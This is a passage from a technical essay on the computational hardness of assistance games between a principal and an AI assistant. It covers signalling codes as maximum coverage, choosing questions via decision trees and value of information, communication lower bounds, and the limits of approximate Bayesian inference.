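The difficulty comes from having to choose both sides of the code together, since each player's side is easy to work out if the other's is fixed. Given the assistant's responses, the principal picks the better signal for each task. Given the principal's signals, the assistant opens the workspace that serves the most tasks behind each signal. But taking turns to improve can leave them stuck. If one tap opens the first workspace and two taps the second, neither signal gets task 6 served. The principal might tap once for task 6 as well as for tasks 1 to 4. Opening the third workspace after one tap would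 then serve three of these tasks instead of four, so the assistant won't switch. Nayyar and colleagues describe the same weakness in methods that improve one agent's strategy at a time.

This is the maximum coverage problem, in which one has to pick $k$ sets from a list so that together they contain as many items as possible. The tasks are the items, the workspaces are the sets, and $k$ is the number of signals. With 100 workspaces and 10 signals there are about 17 trillion selections. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction

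$$1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

of the best possible coverage. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use this to prove that the same limit holds for assistance games. Their reduction needs only a single exchange, in which the principal sends one signal and the assistant responds once. Longer games include this case, so the limit applies to them too.

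The proof depends on signals being scarce. If a principal with six tasks had six signals and could use any of them without disadvantage, each task could have its own signal and the problem would disappear. Scarcity is less plausible when the principal can type a sentence, because there are an enormous number of sentences to choose from. Signals can still be scarce, though, when there are even more things to want. A principal who wants some combination of 300 files could want any of $2^{300}$ combinations, far more than any short message can distinguish. And if the signals are ordinary actions such as clicks, using the clearest one may have a disadvantage for the principal.

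### Why 63% is achievable

The workspaces have diminishing returns. Adding the second workspace to an empty code serves three tasks, but adding it after the first serves only one more. A function with this property is submodular. Formally, if $f(S)$ is the value of a collection $S$, and $S'$ is a smaller collection contained in $S$, then for any new item $x$

$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \le f(S' \cup \{x\}) - f(S')$$

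Because of diminishing returns, the greedy method of always adding the most useful workspace serves at least 63% as many tasks as the best selection. Suppose the best $k$ workspaces would serve 100 tasks and the current selection serves 40. Adding all of the best $k$ would gain at least 60, so at least one of them must gain at least $60/k$. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best selection, and after $k$ choices at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left. This fraction is a quarter for two signals and rises towards $1/e$, about 37%, as the number of signals grows. In the six-task example, the greedy method serves five of the six tasks, which is better than its guarantee of 75%.

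In most assistance games, the principal's action advances the task as well as signaling a preference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a menu that pairs each of the principal's actions with one response. A principal who knows the menu takes the action whose pair gives the highest reward. The value of a menu for a given preference is therefore the reward from its best pair, and this value is again submodular. The greedy method guarantees only half of the best value, because an early pairing that looks good can use up an action needed for a later one.

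Their algorithm gets back to 63% by first allowing blends. For each signal, a blend divides a total weight of 1 among the workspaces that could be the response. A task's score is the total weight, over all signals, of the workspaces that serve it, capped at 1. The sum of these scores is concave in the weights, so standard methods can quickly find the best blend, which scores at least as high as the best real code.

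The algorithm must then turn the blend into a real code, which it can do by picking one response to each signal at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. If a task's score of 1 is spread evenly over $k$ signals, the chance that none of them gets a suitable workspace is $(1-1/k)^k$, which is below $1/e$. So the real code keeps at least 63% of the blend's score on average. *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023) gives the general version of this method, which can also improve the blend as new preferences come in.

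### Learning the code by using it

So far the players have known how common each preference is and worked out a code before starting. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who have to learn one over $T$ rounds. In each round the principal sees a new preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward, which is between 0 and 1. The regret is

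$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) B_T - E_T$$

where $B_T$ is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the $T$ rounds, and $E_T$ is the total that the players actually earned. The players are therefore measured against 63% of the best total.

There are polynomial-time algorithms for both players whose total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The regret per round then shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes, total regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the regret per round takes 4 times as many rounds.

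The principal's algorithm simulates a planner who controls both players. After each round it updates the best blend for the preferences seen so far, and the principal follows their half of the resulting policies. The assistant can't run this simulation because it never sees the preferences, so it learns by trial and error which response earns the most after each of the principal's actions.

Every time the principal changes policy, some of what the assistant has learned becomes wrong. The principal may need to change policy to escape a poor code, but the assistant could not keep up if the principal reassigned the signals every day. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a version of the planner that changes policy only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. They pair it with an assistant that keeps trying alternatives, so that it notices quickly when an old response stops working. If the principal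 changes policy $p$ times, this assistant loses about $\sqrt{pT}$ in total. With $p = \sqrt{T}$, the loss is about $T^{3/4}$, the rate in their theorem.

The shared code makes each change take fewer rounds. The players agree in advance on a random sequence of the principal's actions that means "new policy", and on a way to encode any assistant policy as a second sequence. With 5 actions each and a million rounds, the first sequence takes 18 rounds and the second takes 5. The assistant can then adopt the new policy immediately instead of rediscovering it. The chance that the principal produces the first sequence by accident is less than one in a million.

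No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% with regret that grows reliably more slowly than $T$, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomized algorithm never gives a false "yes" and finds each true "yes" with at least some fixed probability. Most theorists find RP = NP about as implausible as P = NP.

To prove this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a better learner could be used to solve coverage problems. Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of sets where some $k$ sets cover every element from lists where no $k$ sets cover noticeably more than 63% of the elements. One could turn such a list into an assistance game, run the learner on random preferences, and check every pair of policies it used. If some pair served clearly more than 63% of the preferences, then some $k$ sets in the list would have to cover every element.

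### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem is more useful as a proof that efficient learning is possible than as a prediction of performance. For $M_H$ actions of the principal and $M_A$ of the assistant, the main part of the bound without a shared code is

$$M_H^{5/4}\, M_A^{3/4}\, T^{3/4} \log(M_A T)$$

up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and both players have 5 actions, it takes more than a trillion rounds for the bound to fall below the regret of players who never earn anything. With the shared code it takes hundreds of millions. Real performance could be much better, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose.

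The principal also has to run a demanding optimization algorithm, which no person would do. The assistant has to find out after every round how satisfied the principal was, and each preference lasts only one exchange. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to long interactions about a single preference, such as a search through many folders.

The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Suppose there are ten preferences and nine signals, and the assistant has to name the preference. Some fixed code would be right at least 90% of the time, because it can leave out whichever preference turns out to be rarest. But suppose an opponent picks each preference after studying how the players have behaved. For the players to get a preference right more than half the time, the assistant must interpret some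 signal as that preference more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one preference, so with nine signals the players get at least one preference right at most half the time, and the opponent can pick it. Their success rate is then at most 50%, but they would need about 57% to reach even 63% of the best code's success rate. This case is very pessimistic, because people's wants don't change in order to defeat their assistants. Still, the guarantee doesn't cover someone whose wants shift because of what the assistant shows them.

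The assistant also has no private information in this model, although a real one might know that a file is corrupt or a flight is full. When both players have private information, planning is hard even if each makes only one move. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) describes a game in which chance picks a clause of a 3-SAT formula and one of the three variables in it. One player sees the variable and sets it to true or false. The other sees the clause and guesses which variable was picked. They score only if the guess is right and the first player's value makes the clause true. The first player's strategy is a setting of all the variables, so the best strategies score in proportion to the largest number of clauses that any setting satisfies. By Håstad's theorem on 3-SAT, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best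 score unless P = NP.

Over many steps, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard when both players can have private information, because such assistance games are equivalent to two-agent Dec-POMDPs. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, and also prove that the best assistant sometimes has to withhold information. For example, an assistant might know that a backup has failed but be unable to say so directly. If both understand that a short list of files means trouble, the assistant could show the principal a shortened list instead of the full one. The principal would see fewer files but learn that something is wrong, which matters more. If the two could freely tell each other everything they saw, they wouldn't need such codes, and a single planner could again work out what both should do.

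## How hard is it to choose what to ask?

An assistant that can talk to its principal can ask questions instead of relying on codes and hints. But the principal will answer only a limited number of questions, so the assistant has to choose them well. Choosing them well is computationally hard even if every answer is truthful and the assistant has a short list of everything the principal might want.

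### Halving the field

Suppose the principal wants one of eight folders, all equally likely. If the assistant can ask whether the target is in any group of folders, it can halve the remaining folders with each question and always find the target in three questions. If it can only ask about one folder at a time, it needs one question if its first guess is right, two if its second is right, and so on up to seven, since the seventh question distinguishes the last two folders. The average is 35/8, or 4.375 questions.

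The general problem is called the optimal decision tree. As Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) define it in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, the assistant has a list of possible intents $h$ with probabilities $p(h)$ and a list of questions, each with a cost. It knows how the principal would answer every question under every intent. A plan is a tree in which each answer leads to the next question, until only one intent remains. The assistant wants the plan with the lowest expected cost

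$$\sum_h p(h)\, C(h)$$

where $C(h)$ is the total cost of the questions it asks when the intent is $h$. If every question has two possible answers and costs 1, no plan can average fewer questions than the entropy of the intents, which is 3 for eight equally likely folders.

Halving the list is a poor plan when some intents are much likelier than others. If the principal wants Taxes 90% of the time and the other seven folders are equally likely, the assistant should ask about Taxes first. It then needs about 1.3 questions on average.

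When the assistant may ask about any group of intents, the best plan is easy to compute. David Huffman showed in 1952 that one can build it from the bottom up by repeatedly joining the two least likely groups. But a person may be unable to answer the resulting questions, such as whether the target is among 147 unrelated folders. Real questions are about properties that people know their files have, and the best plan becomes hard to compute when the assistant must choose from a limited list of such questions.

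### Why the best plan is hard to find

Hyafil and Rivest's *Constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete* (1976) proves that finding the best plan for asking questions is NP-hard. An exact method can work out the best next question for every set of intents that might remain, but 30 intents give about a billion such sets.

A good approximation can be hard to find too. Suppose an assistant is about to delete 300 files. The principal almost certainly wants none of them, but there is a one in a million chance that they want exactly one. The assistant can ask whether they want a particular file or anything in a particular folder. The folders overlap because of shortcuts. To be certain that the principal wants nothing, the assistant has to hear "no" about folders that together contain every file. Asking about a single file is never better than asking about a folder that contains it,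 since a "no" about the folder rules out at least as much.

The expected number of questions is therefore almost exactly the smallest number of folders that together contain all the files. Finding that number is the set cover problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a solution noticeably smaller than $\ln n$ times the minimum for $n$ files. With 300 files, $\ln n$ is about 5.7. In 2007, Chakaravarthy and colleagues used a reduction from set cover to prove that no polynomial-time method for choosing questions can guarantee a better than logarithmic approximation ratio either.

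### One good question at a time

The obvious shortcut is greedy questioning, where the assistant always asks the question that looks best now and ignores later ones. With yes-or-no questions, this is usually the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly between the two answers.

A question that splits the options evenly can still be a bad first choice. Suppose eight files cover every combination of three properties: being from this year, being signed and being a PDF. An auditor has flagged the files with at least two of these properties. Asking about each property identifies the right file in 3 questions. Asking whether the auditor flagged the file also halves the options, so a greedy assistant might start with that. But any question about a property then splits the remaining four files three to one, and the assistant needs 3.25 questions on average.

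Greedy methods nevertheless come within a logarithmic factor of the best plan. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) gives a short argument for a related method that picks several questions at once. Suppose the best plan never needs more than $k$ questions for $n$ intents. If we follow it from the start, always taking the answer that leaves the most intents, we eventually reach a question for which every answer leaves at most half of the $n$ intents. Asking all the questions on this path, including the last, takes at most $k$ questions and leaves at most half of the intents, whatever the principal answers. The assistant can repeat this on the intents that remain, finishing after about $\log_2 n$ rounds and at most about $k \log_2 n$ questions.

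The assistant doesn't know the best plan, so it has to find such a group of questions itself. Szyfelbein treats this as a maximum coverage problem, like agreeing on a code with few signals. Here the items to cover are pairs of intents that the answers should distinguish. Solving the problem approximately weakens the guarantee by a constant factor. The final plan is within a factor of $3.65 \log_2 n$ of the best worst case and, for equally likely intents, within a factor of $7.3 \log_2 n$ of the best average.

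Zhuo and Nagarajan prove a similar guarantee for one question at a time, with any probabilities, any costs and any number of possible answers. Let $V$ be the set of remaining intents and $V_r$ the set that would remain after answer $r$. Their rule picks the question $q$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{c(q)} \sum_r P(r)\,\big(|V| - |V_r|\big)$$

This is the expected number of intents that the answer rules out, divided by the question's cost $c(q)$. When the principal wants Taxes 90% of the time, asking about Taxes rules out $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 1 = 6.4$ folders on average, compared with 4 for a question that halves the list, so the rule picks the Taxes question, which is the better one. Questions that require a lot of thought, like the offers in MacIver's example, can be given a higher cost.

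On average, the rule asks at most $8(1 + \ln n)$ times as many questions as the best possible plan, where $n$ is the number of possible intents. Zhuo and Nagarajan estimate that earlier guarantees of this generality had constants above 100. But the ratio for 1,024 intents is still about 63, so if the best plan averages 10 questions, the guarantee ensures only that the rule averages fewer than 640. The theorem is more useful as evidence that greedy questioning can't fail arbitrarily badly than as a forecast of how many questions an assistant will ask.

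These guarantees assume correct answers. If errors are independent and each answer's chance of being wrong is below one half by some fixed margin, the assistant can compensate by repeating its questions. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) cites a method by Kääriäinen that turns a plan with $C$ questions into one with about $C \log C \log\log C$. Repeating a question doesn't help when the principal misremembers where a file is, because they will give the same wrong answer again.

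The assistant also loses a lot if it can't wait for each answer before asking the next question. In the earlier example of a binary tree with 1,024 target folders, suppose the assistant can ask whether the target is in the left part of any upper folder, the right part or neither. In a conversation, it starts at the top and needs 10 questions. If it has to send all its questions in one email, it must ask about all 512 upper folders on the lowest level, because only those questions separate the two targets inside each folder. With two emails, 16 questions in each are enough. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) proves that this pattern roughly holds in general. With $r$ batches of questions and $n$ intents, the unavoidable worst-case loss compared with a full conversation is about $n^{1/r}$, up to factors that depend on $r$ and $\log n$. For 1,024 intents, $n^{1/r}$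 is 1,024 for one batch, 32 for two and 4 for five.

### Equally likely intents

The logarithmic limit comes from cases like the 300 files, where one intent is far likelier than the rest. If all intents are equally likely, the best known result only says that ratios below 4 are NP-hard to guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that greedy questioning is within a factor of order

$$\frac{\log n}{\log C}$$

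where $C$ is the average number of questions in the best plan. So the greedy method is at its worst when a very short plan exists. If every question has two answers and the best plan needs about $\sqrt{n}$ questions, the ratio is at most 12 however large $n$ is.

This bound leads to a slower method with a better guarantee. It first runs the greedy method. If the greedy plan is long, the slower method keeps it, because the bound then guarantees a good ratio. If the greedy plan is short, the best plan must be short too, so the slower method can search exhaustively for a good way to start. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this gives a ratio of about $9/\alpha$ in roughly $2^{n^\alpha}$ time.

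Li and colleagues then argue that, if ETH holds, no ratio that grows with $n$, however slowly, is NP-hard to achieve. Suppose a reduction from 3-SAT proved such a ratio hard and turned a formula with $n$ variables into a problem with $n^3$ intents. For large enough $n$, the ratio exceeds 90, which the slower method achieves with $\alpha = 0.1$. One could then solve 3-SAT in about $2^{(n^3)^{0.1}} = 2^{n^{0.3}}$ time, which would contradict ETH. Because the ratio keeps growing, one can make $\alpha$, and with it the exponent, as small as one likes.

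ETH is false, but the argument only requires the weaker assumption that 3-SAT has no algorithm that runs in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, such as $n^{0.3}$ or $n^{0.01}$. The running time that Computational Complexity reports for OpenAI's algorithm is far longer than that. For a million variables, with the unknown constant set to 1, its exponent is about 967,000, compared with about 63 for $n^{0.3}$. Li and colleagues state ETH in this weaker form in a footnote, so their proof works as written if the footnote is taken as the assumption. The weaker assumption has lost some support, since ETH would have implied it, but nobody has refuted it.

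### When an answer is worth nothing by itself

An assistant may not need to know exactly what the principal wants, only enough to choose a good action. The usual way to measure a question is then its value of information, the expected improvement in the assistant's decision. If the assistant asks a set of questions $A$ and then picks the best action $a$, the expected result is

$$\sum_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answers})\, \max_a \sum_h P(h \mid \text{answers})\, U(a,h)$$

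where $U(a,h)$ is how good the action is for a principal with intent $h$. The value of the questions is the difference between this and the best result without asking.

Greedy questioning can fail completely by this measure. Suppose the principal has two tax forms, one from 2024 and one from 2025, and refers to them by number. The assistant doesn't know which number the principal wants, or whether they count from the oldest or the newest. All combinations are equally likely. Either answer alone leaves even odds between the forms, so each question has a value of zero on its own. The two answers together identify the form, but an assistant that considers one question at a time would see no reason to ask either.

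Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, describe the property that rules this out. It extends the diminishing returns of submodular functions to plans that depend on earlier answers. Write $\Delta(q \mid x)$ for the expected gain from question $q$ after the answers $x$. The property holds if

$$\Delta(q \mid x') \le \Delta(q \mid x)$$

whenever $x'$ contains all the answers in $x$ and possibly more. The total probability of the intents that the answers have ruled out has this property, but the quality of the decision about the tax forms doesn't. The question about counting gains nothing before the principal has given the number and settles everything afterwards.

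If the property holds and more answers never hurt, an assistant that can ask $k$ questions gets at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible expected gain by choosing greedily, the same 63% as for agreeing on a code. If the assistant instead has to reach a target at the lowest cost, Golovin and Krause bound the greedy method's cost by the lowest possible cost times the square of a logarithm. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) reduces that factor to a plain logarithm. Without the property, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method for choosing among $m$ questions can guarantee noticeably more than a fraction $1/m$ of the best value.

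Even calculating the value of a given set of questions can be hard. With 30 yes-or-no questions, the formula sums over about a billion combinations of answers. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the calculation is #P-complete even in a naive Bayes model, where every answer depends only on a single hidden variable. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as how many variable settings satisfy a logical formula, and its hardest members are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

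Choosing the best $k$ questions is harder still. Krause and Guestrin show that it is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete for polytrees, which are Bayesian networks without loops. Roughly, this means searching for a solution when even checking one candidate requires counting. Inferring the most probable explanation in such networks is easy if each variable depends directly on only a few others. An assistant may therefore be able to quickly interpret any answers it gets, yet have no fast way to find the best questions.

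The problem is tractable when the hidden facts form a chain. Suppose a principal's day has 48 half-hour slots, and what they work on in each slot depends only on what they worked on in the slot before. The assistant tries to show the right files all day, and can ask up to four times what they are working on now. Once it knows the task at 11:00, knowing the earlier tasks doesn't help it predict the afternoon. It can therefore work out the best questions separately for each of the roughly 1,200 stretches between two slots, then combine the results. Krause and Guestrin's algorithm uses this to find the best schedule, even when the next time to ask can depend on the last answer. But if the assistant serves several people whose tasks affect one another, finding the best schedule is intractable again.

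The difficulty of calculating exact values matters less in practice, because the assistant can estimate them by simulating random answers. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) combines such estimates with greedy selection and, with high probability, achieves almost 63% of the best possible information gain. This guarantee applies to questions the assistant picks in advance. No polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP. The guarantee covers how much uncertainty the answers remove, but not whether they lead to better decisions.

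### Asking by showing options

Instead of asking about properties, an assistant can show a few options and ask which one the principal likes best. Suppose a principal needs a flight and cares about one of three things, all equally likely. The four available flights are worth:

| Flight | If they want a low price | If they want a short trip | If they want to leave late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
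| B | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the assistant has to book without asking, it should choose D, which is worth 6. If it can show two flights and book the one the principal picks, the best pair is D and any other flight, which is worth 7 on average. Showing A and B is worth about 6.3.

An assistant might instead show two flights just to learn what the principal prefers, and then book any of the four. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, under very general assumptions, the best set of options to offer is also the best set to ask about.

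Any question can be turned into an offer by replacing each option with what the assistant would book after the principal picked it. For example, if the assistant asks about A and B, a principal who wants to leave late answers B. The best booking after that answer is D, so D replaces B and the offer is A and D. The principal's favourite in the offer is at least as good for them as the booking they would have got from the question, so the best offer is worth at least as much as the best question. The best question is also worth at least as much as the best offer, because the assistant can ask about the same options and book whatever the principal picks.

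This makes the computation much easier, because the value of an offer has diminishing returns. To pick 5 options out of 100, an exhaustive search compares about 75 million sets. A greedy assistant adds one option at a time, choosing whichever raises the value of the set most. This takes 490 comparisons and gets at least 63% of the best possible value. Viappiani and Boutilier also prove worst-case guarantees for principals who sometimes pick the wrong option. Their theorem covers only a single question followed by a decision, so it doesn't apply to options that are worth showing only because of the questions they make possible later.

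### How much has to be said

If computation took no time, the assistant could find the best plan of questions, but the principal would still have to answer them, and the answers might be too long for anyone to give.

A principal who wants some combination of 30 optional extras for a trip can specify it with 30 yes-or-no answers. But suppose the best combination also depends on prices that only the assistant knows, including discounts for particular combinations. The principal knows the value $v(S)$ of every combination $S$, the assistant knows its cost $c(S)$, and together they want to maximize $v(S) - c(S)$. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) studies an equivalent problem, in which two people with private preferences divide a set of items. It proves that if any preferences are possible, finding the best division takes at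 least as much communication as describing one person's preferences in full, which for 30 items means more than a billion numbers.

The argument is short. Consider the cases where the cost of every combination happens to equal its worth, so that all combinations are equally good. Suppose that two different worths, $v$ and $w$, lead to exactly the same conversation in these cases, ending with the choice of $S$. The principal's messages depend only on the worth and on what the two have said so far, and the assistant's only on the cost and on what they have said. The same conversation must therefore also take place when the worth is $v$ and the cost is $w$. For $S$ to be the best choice then, every other combination $T$ must satisfy

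$$v(S) - w(S) \ge v(T) - w(T)$$

Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the opposite inequality, so $v - w$ is the same for every combination. Since it is 0 for the empty combination, $v$ and $w$ are identical. Each possible way of assigning worths to the combinations therefore needs its own conversation. Even if each combination is worth only 0 or 1, and adding an extra never lowers the worth, some conversations about 30 extras need at least 155 million bits.

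Settling for a good answer doesn't always help. When two people divide items, giving everything to the person who values the whole set more achieves at least half of the best total value. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing any larger fraction takes an exponential amount of communication, and that for some distributions of preferences even the average conversation is exponentially long. What does help is knowing that the preferences have a simple form. For two people and 30 items, the results are:

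| What is known about preferences | To find the best division | To get close |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Over a billion numbers | 155 million bits for more than half of the best value |
| Each further item adds less | At least 155 million numbers | 60 numbers for half of the best value |
| Items are substitutes, or their values simply add up | One price per item identifies it | Polynomial communication for any accuracy |
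| Items are identical | 30 numbers | Bits proportional to $\log 30$ for any fixed accuracy |

The bounds don't apply when only one party has private information. For example, if the assistant can show the principal a short price list, the principal can choose alone. The exponential cases require both complicated preferences and complicated facts, such as a discount for every combination of items.

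### Agreeing on what is good

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages people and AI systems need before they agree on how good something is. There are $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, and each task has up to $D$ possible states. For each task, a function $f$ gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and possibly different prior beliefs. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of $f$. For a principal $H$ and an assistant $A$, agreement on a task means that

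$$\Pr\Big[\,\big|E_H[f] - E_A[f]\big| \le \epsilon\,\Big] > 1 - \delta$$

where $E_H[f]$ and $E_A[f]$ are their expected scores given everything they know by then.

In such an exchange, one party can infer what the other knows from a single number. Suppose archiving a folder is worth 1 if the accountant has finished with it and the backup has worked, and 0 otherwise. Only the principal knows about the accountant, and only the assistant knows about the backup. Before learning this, both gave each condition a 50% chance of being true. If the principal estimates the value at 0.5, the assistant can infer that the accountant has finished, because the estimate would otherwise be 0. The assistant then replies with 1 if the backup worked or 0 if it didn't, and they agree after two messages.

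Scott Aaronson had shown that when two agents start from the same prior, about $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ messages are enough, however many states there are. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 messages. Nayebi drops the shared prior, which assistance games take for granted, and proves that two agents can agree on one task after about

$$D + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

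messages. The second term is 10,000 in the same example, but $D$ can be astronomical, such as $2^{300}$ for a computer with 300 files. For more tasks and agents, the bound is of order $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\epsilon^2\delta^2)$.

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that agents with different priors need $D$ messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no protocol can avoid the growth in communication as the number of tasks or agents becomes exponential, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi gives explicit algorithms that still reach agreement with high probability, but the algorithms' running time grows exponentially with the number of states, tasks and agents.

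Many requests also don't require agreement in this sense. A principal and an assistant can rate archiving a folder differently, at 0.6 and 0.9, and still both think it is the best thing to do. If the principal can say "archive it", one message is enough. Nayebi's bounds are most relevant where the assistant has to judge many different situations on the principal's behalf without checking each one. The paper's suggestions for making agreement feasible include avoiding very large state spaces.

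## What do tractable approximations lose?

Practical systems seldom compute exactly what a principal wants. They sample a few explanations, use a simplified model of the principal, or train a neural network to guess. But accepting a roughly right answer does not, in general, make Bayesian inference much easier to compute. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, point out that finding an approximately most probable explanation is also NP-hard unless the inputs are restricted.

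### Four ways to be roughly right

"Roughly right" is ambiguous, and Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes four meanings:

| Type of approximation | What the assistant's explanation must do | A fast method would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Be nearly as probable as the best explanation | P = NP |
| Structure | Resemble the best explanation | P = NP |
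| Rank | Be one of the $m$ most probable explanations | P = NP |
| Expectation | Probably be the best explanation | NP is contained in BPP |

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm answers correctly with probability clearly above one half. Most theorists think it equals P.

A small addition to the folder puzzle shows why all four are hard. The principal wants some of 300 files, and the assistant has a record of the folders they opened and flagged. Suppose all lists of wanted files are equally likely beforehand, and there is a 10% chance that the principal is just browsing, which means they open and flag folders regardless of which files they want. If some list fits the record, the best explanation combines that list with "not browsing", and it is nine times as probable as any explanation that includes browsing. If no list fits, the principal must be browsing.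 Finding out whether the best explanation includes browsing therefore answers the original NP-hard question.

An assistant that only has to find an explanation at least half as probable as the best one still has to determine correctly whether browsing is the best explanation. A looser requirement doesn't help, because the problem can be modified to make browsing rarer. Accepting any of the ten best explanations doesn't help either. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a lucky number from 1 to 10, splits every explanation into ten equally probable versions. If any list fits, the ten best explanations then all rule out browsing. Kwisthout's proof for ranks uses the same trick.

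It is easy to produce an answer that resembles the best explanation but is useless. Tossing a coin for each file gets about half of them right, but the assistant doesn't know which half. Determining even one particular part of the best explanation, such as the part about browsing, is NP-hard.

Suppose a fast randomized method got the browsing right 60% of the time on every record. The majority answer from 1,000 independent runs would be wrong less than one time in a billion, so the method would in effect solve the NP-hard problem.

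### Why sampling often works anyway

Sampling programs often run quickly and give good answers, so people who use them may find these theorems hard to believe. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that such programs work well only on inputs whose structure makes the problem easy. Anyone who claims that an approximation is fast should therefore say what that structure is.

In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, one could store the correct answers to those and get a fast exact method. They compare such a heuristic to a bird that flies well in ordinary weather but fails in an extreme storm. Explaining why the heuristic succeeds therefore requires describing the inputs it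 usually receives as well as how it works.

Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, say that a proper claim of tractable approximation should define the kind of approximation, name the features of the input that stay small, prove that the approximation is fast when those features are small, and give evidence that they are small in practice.

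In one worked example, many relevant facts are hidden from the assistant. It might not know whether a deadline is close or whether a colleague has moved a file. The assistant looks for the explanation of the principal's behaviour that is the most probable one in the largest number of combinations of these facts. It can pick combinations at random, find the most probable explanation in each, and choose the one that comes up most often.

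If one explanation wins in 90% of the combinations of hidden facts, a vote over 15 samples is wrong less than once in 10,000. If it beats a single rival by 50.01% to 49.99%, the assistant needs more than 100 million samples to be 99% sure. Sampling is therefore fast only if the hidden facts rarely change the winner. The assistant also needs to find the winner in each sample quickly, which it can do if the network has low treewidth and each variable has few values.

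The approximation matters because Kwisthout and van Rooij report that exact computation stays intractable under the same conditions. But they offer little evidence that people meet these conditions. They argue that low treewidth helps prevent overfitting, and they know of no study that measured how often hidden facts change the best explanation.

Kwisthout proves that sampling can also work in networks with high treewidth if the problem is restricted to cases where the best explanation has a high probability. If an assistant could draw explanations at random according to their probability given the record, one with probability 0.9 would soon be clearly the most frequent. But drawing them is difficult. A simple method is to simulate principals with random goals and keep the runs that match the record. If a typical record has a prior probability of one in a million, the assistant has to simulate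 about a million principals for each match.

Kwisthout also argued that the other three kinds of approximation need low treewidth to be efficient on arbitrary networks. That argument assumed ETH, which *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* contradicts, so the claim needs a new proof. The paper's algorithm also counts the solutions of a formula, which is close to what computing an exact probability requires, but its running time is still far from polynomial.

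Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, considers three interpretations of the claim in psychology that the mind approximates Bayesian inference by carrying out a different computation, and finds problems with each. Developers of an assistant can at least run the program and compare its answers with exact ones on small cases. But they learn little about large cases this way unless the small and large cases share the structure that makes the approximation work.

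### A simplified model of the person

Even an assistant that does its inference exactly usually relies on an approximate model of the principal, such as noisy rationality. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in 2022 that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour that the model misses can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

Very rare actions show how this can happen. Under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, a principal who deletes an archive instead of keeping it one time in a million must value keeping it 13.8 more than deleting it. Suppose a habit of checking twice before deleting anything, which the model leaves out, lowers the rate to one in a trillion. The principal's behaviour has changed in fewer than one in a million cases, but an assistant that knew the exact rate would now infer a difference of 27.6 instead of 13.8. The error grows without limit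 as the habit makes deletion rarer.

Hong and colleagues also found a condition that rules this out. Let $\theta$ be the true reward weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that fit the principal's behaviour best. Write $\pi$ for the actual behaviour and $\tilde\pi_\theta$ for what the model predicts under the true weights. Suppose the logarithm of the model's probabilities is strongly concave in the weights, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Then

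$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi_\theta)$$

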